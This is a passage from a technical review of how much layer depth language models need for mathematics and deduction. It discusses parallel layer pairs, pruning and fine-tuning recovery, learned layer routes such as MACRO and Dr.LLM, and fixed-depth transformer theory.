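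Full recovery therefore proves that the shorter stack is enough. Partial recovery is only weak evidence of a depth limit, because the training may have been too short or used the wrong text or a poor learning rate. To make a good case for a depth limit, researchers would have to show that recovery stops at about the same level when they increase the training budget and change the method. It should also stop at a lower level on problems with more dependent steps.

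Recovery also doesn't show how the original model did the task. In the Mount Fuji example, the currency layer could learn to add "yen" directly from "Mount Fuji". The retrained model would then no longer need Japan as an intermediate step, even though the original model would have relied on it. This shortcut wouldn't help with a mountain that was missing from the training text, so a test after retraining should use new combinations of facts.

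The paired models probably didn't fail just because they had too few layers in sequence. Qwen3 4B has 36 layers, so with nine pairs it still has 27 in sequence, yet it solved only 3.6% of GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which has 28 layers and fewer weights, solves 65% when run normally. One extra layer can't plausibly account for that difference. A sequence of 27 layers is probably long enough for grade-school mathematics if the model is trained that way from the start. Qwen3 4B was trained with 36, and running layers in parallel interfered with what it had learned, either by cutting connections it needed or by disturbing its layers' inputs.

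### Fine-tuning paired layers

Calvo González and colleagues ran six pairs of layers in parallel in Llama 3.2 3B, which lowered its MMLU accuracy from 56.1% to 46.9%, or 83.6% of the baseline. They then trained only those twelve layers on random samples of general text. After 8,192 training steps with two samples each, accuracy had risen to 53.0%, or 94.4% of the baseline. With a correction for guessing, the share of baseline accuracy retained rose from 71% to 90%. With more training, accuracy settled at around 52–53%.

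About two thirds of the lost points came back after training on roughly 16,000 text samples with the pairs still running in parallel, so the missing connections can't have been essential for those points. Calvo González and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign of a fundamental trade-off between speed and capability. This is possible, but they report only one learning rate and a very small batch, and they froze the other 16 layers. They also don't report how the same training affects the unmodified model, so part of the gap could be a side effect of the fine-tuning.

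The most direct evidence on mathematics is the earlier result that fine-tuning the paired layers of Qwen3 4B recovered more than half of its GSM8K accuracy. This suggests that much of the loss isn't due to missing depth, but it doesn't show whether the layers learned to work with their new inputs or found another way to do the calculations.

### Fine-tuning after pruning

Pruning reduces depth too, but it removes weights, which could also explain a failure to recover. The pruning studies have the advantage of testing recovery in mathematics under several training methods.

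Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from three models and trained every remaining weight on GSM8K's training problems. The unpruned version of each model generated eight solutions per problem, giving almost 60,000 examples. The table compares two of the results with the recovery on MMLU.

| Model | Change | Test | Before training | After training | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
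| Llama 3.2 3B | Six pairs in parallel | MMLU | 46.9% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 layers removed | GSM8K | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 of 28 layers removed | GSM8K | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |

The models in all three rows regained a similar share of the lost points, at 66%, 65% and 72%. This similarity is mostly a coincidence, because the pruned models were trained on the kind of problem in the test and the paired model was not. More importantly, models that scored only 1–2% before training recovered most of their lost mathematical ability with 24 or 21 layers, so those low scores are weak evidence of how many layers GSM8K needs.

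The third model, Mistral 7B, reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning. This low score is weak evidence of a depth limit, because another training method did much better. Shrestha and colleagues also trained a version of Mistral with seven layers removed, first on general instructions and then on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, and it reached 28.5%. It stayed near that level for 1,500 steps and then deteriorated sharply.

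Llama can also score higher than 51.5%. A similarly pruned Llama reached 60.1% after training on the unpruned model's answers to a broad set of instructions, instead of on GSM8K. With the same prompts but the dataset's original answers, it reached only 37.2%, about 23 points lower.

Comparing models of equal depth gives more evidence that something besides depth limits recovery. Shrestha and colleagues pruned seven layers from Qwen in two ways and trained both versions on the same data. The version that lost the layers whose outputs most resembled their inputs recovered 33% of its original GSM8K score. For the other version, they removed layers one at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal lowered a benchmark score least, and it recovered 58%. Both versions had 21 layers, so the difference must come from which layers were removed. The second method didn't help Llama, however.

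Fine-tuning only partly restores accuracy on short sums, as it does on the written solutions in GSM8K. On arithmetic questions with one-token answers, the fine-tuned Llama scored about 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. Shrestha and colleagues state that they haven't shown recovery to be impossible, and their results from different training methods are the best reason to agree with them.

### Minitron

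One could object that these fine-tuning runs were small. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a public model that Sreenivas and colleagues described in 2024, had a much larger training run. Its developers removed half of Llama 3.1 8B's layers, leaving 16, and then trained the remaining model to imitate the unpruned one on about 94 billion tokens of text.

After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned Minitron on instructions, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on a programming benchmark, which they report as 49.2% and 34.3% of the baseline. The GSM8K figures imply a baseline of about 49%, so it can't have been the instruction-tuned Llama that scores 79.3%. On the one-token sums, the original Llama scored 58%. Accuracy fell to 13% after pruning, barely above chance, and the later training did not restore it.

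This is the strongest evidence here for a lasting effect of lost depth, but Shrestha and colleagues treat it only as suggestive. Minitron lost twice the share of layers that their own models did, and its developers chose the layers to remove and the training data differently. The public version also hadn't gone through later training on mathematics, code and human preferences, and the developers reported stronger results only after that training.

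Minitron lost half of the weights in its layers along with half of its depth, and these results don't separate the effects of the two. A better comparison would be a model that keeps all 32 layers but runs them as 16 pairs, trained on the same 94 billion tokens. If that model matched the unmodified Llama, most of Minitron's losses would be due to the missing weights.

### Whether longer solutions can replace layers

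A model with fewer sequential layers could in principle compensate by writing out more steps. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that pruning layers harms test-time scaling, the improvement a model gets from doing more computation as it answers. Shrestha and colleagues cite it for the explanation that pruned models get stuck repeating themselves.

However, repetition wasn't the main cause in their own single-layer tests. A simpler explanation is that writing more steps helps only if the model can carry out each step. Showing more working doesn't help someone who has forgotten the multiplication table get 32 × 6 right. Errors are also more likely to add up in a longer solution.

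A pruned model could still gain from splitting problems into smaller steps than the unpruned model uses. To test this, researchers would have to fine-tune it on solutions written in those smaller steps. The solutions in the GSM8K experiment came from the unpruned models, which did not need to write out steps that their full stack of layers could compute internally.

### Running frozen layers along a different route

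Three studies improved frozen models by learning or searching for a route, which is an ordered list of the layers to run. All three tested mathematics. If any unfamiliar input ruined a model's performance in mathematics, these improvements should be impossible.

*Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) kept the layers in order but gave each one a router, a small network that reads the residual stream and decides whether to skip the layer, run it once or run it twice. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper of almost the same name, predicted the whole route from the question before running the model. It grouped neighbouring layers into segments of up to four and skipped or repeated each segment as a unit. *MACRO* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) searched for a single route to use on a whole benchmark.

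| Study | Result in mathematics | Layer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Heakl and colleagues | Gains of 1.4–4.0 points on DART-Math in six models | About 1–3% fewer |
| Li and colleagues | Gains of 0.8–3.5 points on DART-Math in Llama 3.2 3B | Slightly fewer, measured on another model |
| Batorski and colleagues | From 42.8% to 63.6% on GSM8K in Qwen3-1.7B | More: 33 instead of 28 in their example |

DART-Math is a set of mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The gains on it are small, but they come from models whose layers often receive inputs that did not occur in training.

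In the MACRO example, Qwen3-1.7B runs layers 0 to 7, goes back to layer 3, and continues to the end, so layers 3 to 7 run twice. Layer 3 normally receives the output of layer 2, but on the second pass it receives the output of layer 7. This route reached 69.5%, while the average over three separate searches was 63.6%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Across 13 benchmarks, the average gain fell from 12.7 points for the 1.7B model to 1.5 for the 4B model and under 1 point for the 8B and 14B models.

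The extra layer runs may not have given the small model any new reasoning ability. Batorski and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the probability of the correct answer through the layers, with the model's written reasoning held fixed. In the normal run, the answer could become likely in the middle layers and then less likely near the output. With the new route, it stayed likely to the end. They suggest that the route helps the model express an answer it has already computed. Some of the baseline scores support this. Qwen3-1.7B scored 27% on a test of multi-step arithmetic when run normally, and 84% with a route found for that test. Repeating a few layers could not easily produce such a large gain unless the model already had most of the ability.

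### Why a chosen route differs from an arbitrary one

Running layers in parallel applies the same change to every question, and researchers choose that change without checking which one suits mathematics. A search instead tries many routes through the layers and keeps the ones that work. The normal order is usually among the candidates, so the best result on the questions used for the search can't be worse than the original model's.

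The advantage is greatest when the search uses the correct answer to each question. To collect examples for training their predictor, Li and colleagues searched for a route separately for each question and counted the question as solved if any route produced the correct answer. On the easiest DART-Math level, this raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 37.7% to 85.0%. Routes that only skipped layers raised it to 45.3%. The search found a shorter route that produced the correct answer for 34% of the questions that a model normally got wrong.

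As with back-patching, luck could explain a good part of this, because the search had many attempts at each question. Repeated attempts help even without rerouting. Li and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B write five random answers with its layers in the normal order, and counted a question as solved if at least one was right. This raised its average from 32.8% to 43.8%. Five predicted routes reached 51.2%, so the routes add something beyond extra attempts. With a single attempt and no access to the answer, however, the gain is the few points in the table.

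The successful routes also stay close to the normal one. Li and colleagues found that most consisted of short sequences of neighbouring layers, seldom repeated more than once, and that long jumps were rare. The routers that Heakl and colleagues trained skip 7.6% of layers and repeat 2.3%. Both methods leave nearly all neighbouring layers in their trained order, whereas running layers in parallel pairs cuts about half of the connections between neighbours in the stretch it covers.

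A control experiment by Heakl and colleagues shows that a badly chosen route lowers accuracy. Their Llama 3B model scored 35.2% on DART-Math normally and 38.6% when each router read the stream just before its own layer, but only 30.0% when all the routers read just the model's initial token vectors. Fixed pruning did more harm in experiments by Li and colleagues, where a standard method that removes the same layers for every question cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the easiest level from 51.1% to 16.3%.

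The trained routers may not work well outside their original tests. On GSM8K, which the routers hadn't been trained on, Heakl and colleagues report an average gain of only 0.4 points across four models, well within the uncertainty of each score. When Batorski and colleagues tested the same method on 13 benchmarks, it lowered the average score in five of six models. They were promoting a competing method, but they ran both methods on the same models and benchmarks.

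These studies show that mathematics doesn't always fail when a layer receives unfamiliar input. They don't show that the lost connections in a parallel run are harmless, because nobody chose the parallel layers as carefully as these routes. A fairer comparison would search for the best layers to pair using GSM8K training problems, then test them on new problems. If Qwen3 4B stayed near its original 85% with some set of nine pairs, that would suggest the drop to 3.6% had more to do with which layers ran in parallel than with how many.

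### What the theory of fixed depth covers

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) summarises a limit that Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023. Under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't perfectly solve planning problems, or decide what follows from a set of if-then rules, without writing intermediate steps. The assumptions are needed because nobody has proved that such problems can't be broken into a few large parallel steps, although most experts believe they can't.

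The result concerns problems that can grow without limit. For any fixed number of layers, some set of rules is too large for the model to handle correctly every time. The result doesn't give a size at which a 32-layer model must fail, and a model can do very well on small problems without solving all of them.

Problems with many steps don't always need many layers. Suppose each of a thousand numbered boxes contains the number of another box, and the task is to start at box 1 and follow the numbers for eight steps. A model that follows one number per layer needs eight layers. But if the model first works out where two steps lead from every box, it can combine those results to get four steps, and then eight.

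| Round | Steps each box can look ahead |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A round may take more than one layer, and the model must hold the results for all the boxes at once, but this still saves many layers on long chains.

GSM8K's grade-school problems take two to eight steps, and the model can write each one down. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that these problems need 32 layers, or that 27 are too few. It also doesn't predict how a trained model spreads its work over its layers. A model could use ten layers for a calculation that three could do, and it would still fail if running layers in parallel disrupted the ten-layer computation.

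Learning is a separate difficulty. Vompa and Tammet cite a result that gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can need exponentially many steps to learn a serial computation from final answers alone. A network of a given depth may therefore have suitable weights that ordinary training would never find. This is another reason not to treat incomplete recovery as a depth limit, and it suggests that training on written intermediate steps is the fairer test.

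### Proofs with a known number of steps

Small models trained on artificial problems avoid much of this uncertainty, because researchers know how many dependent steps each problem needs. Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer transformers to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. For example, the facts might be that the road is wet and that it is freezing. One rule is that a wet road in freezing weather is icy, and another is that the school closes if the road is icy. Deciding whether the school closes takes two steps. The training problems had up to 30 statements and needed up to six steps, while the tests went up to 60 statements and 12 steps.

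The study compared direct-answer models with models that wrote out the proof. It also trained some models to do both from the same problem, without letting the direct answer use the written proof. The table gives the average effect of this joint training on the accuracy of direct answers.

| Test problems | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 statements, up to 6 steps | 18.9 |
| Up to 30 statements, 7–12 steps | 5.3 |
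| Up to 60 statements, up to 6 steps | 15.4 |
| Up to 60 statements, 7–12 steps | 0.6 |

The effect in the first row is large even with its uncertainty of about 8 points. Without joint training, the gap between direct answers and written proofs would have looked like a lack of depth, but this change in training alone closed part of it. The gain was much smaller for proofs longer than those in training.

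Adding layers also helped. In deep enough models, direct answers were nearly as accurate as written proofs across different kinds and sizes of problem, but the models still had to write out their steps to handle proofs longer than any in training. Depth and training therefore both matter, even in a small model built for one task.

Knowing the number of steps isn't enough if the model can guess the answer without taking them. In randomly generated problems, Vompa and Tammet found that the number of times the queried statement appeared correlated at 0.43 with whether it was provable. A model could therefore do well on long proofs with a shallow count, which is accumulated lookup. Running the layers in parallel would probably do little harm to a model that had learned to count this way, and researchers could wrongly conclude that deduction doesn't need layer order. The usual way of balancing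 the problems also left unprovable ones simpler on average, which gave the model another clue. To remove such clues, Vompa and Tammet built pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation between appearances and provability to 0.08.

Looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, would allow an even cleaner test. Li and colleagues note that earlier looped models could solve longer algorithmic problems with more loops. Because the block is trained to take its own output as input, running fewer loops removes depth without giving it unfamiliar inputs. In the box problem, a model that follows one number per loop and runs only four loops should solve four-step chains but fail on eight-step chains. A model that has learned the doubling method should solve both in only three loops.

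A small experiment that needs little computing power could apply the same idea to parallel runs. Researchers could train an eight-layer model on proofs of known length, run its layers as four pairs, and retrain it until its accuracy stops rising. They could then compare it with a model trained with four pairs from the start. If retraining restored accuracy on short proofs but not long ones, and the second model failed on the same long proofs, missing depth would be the likely cause. If only the retrained model failed, the cause would more likely be what its layers had learned before they were paired.
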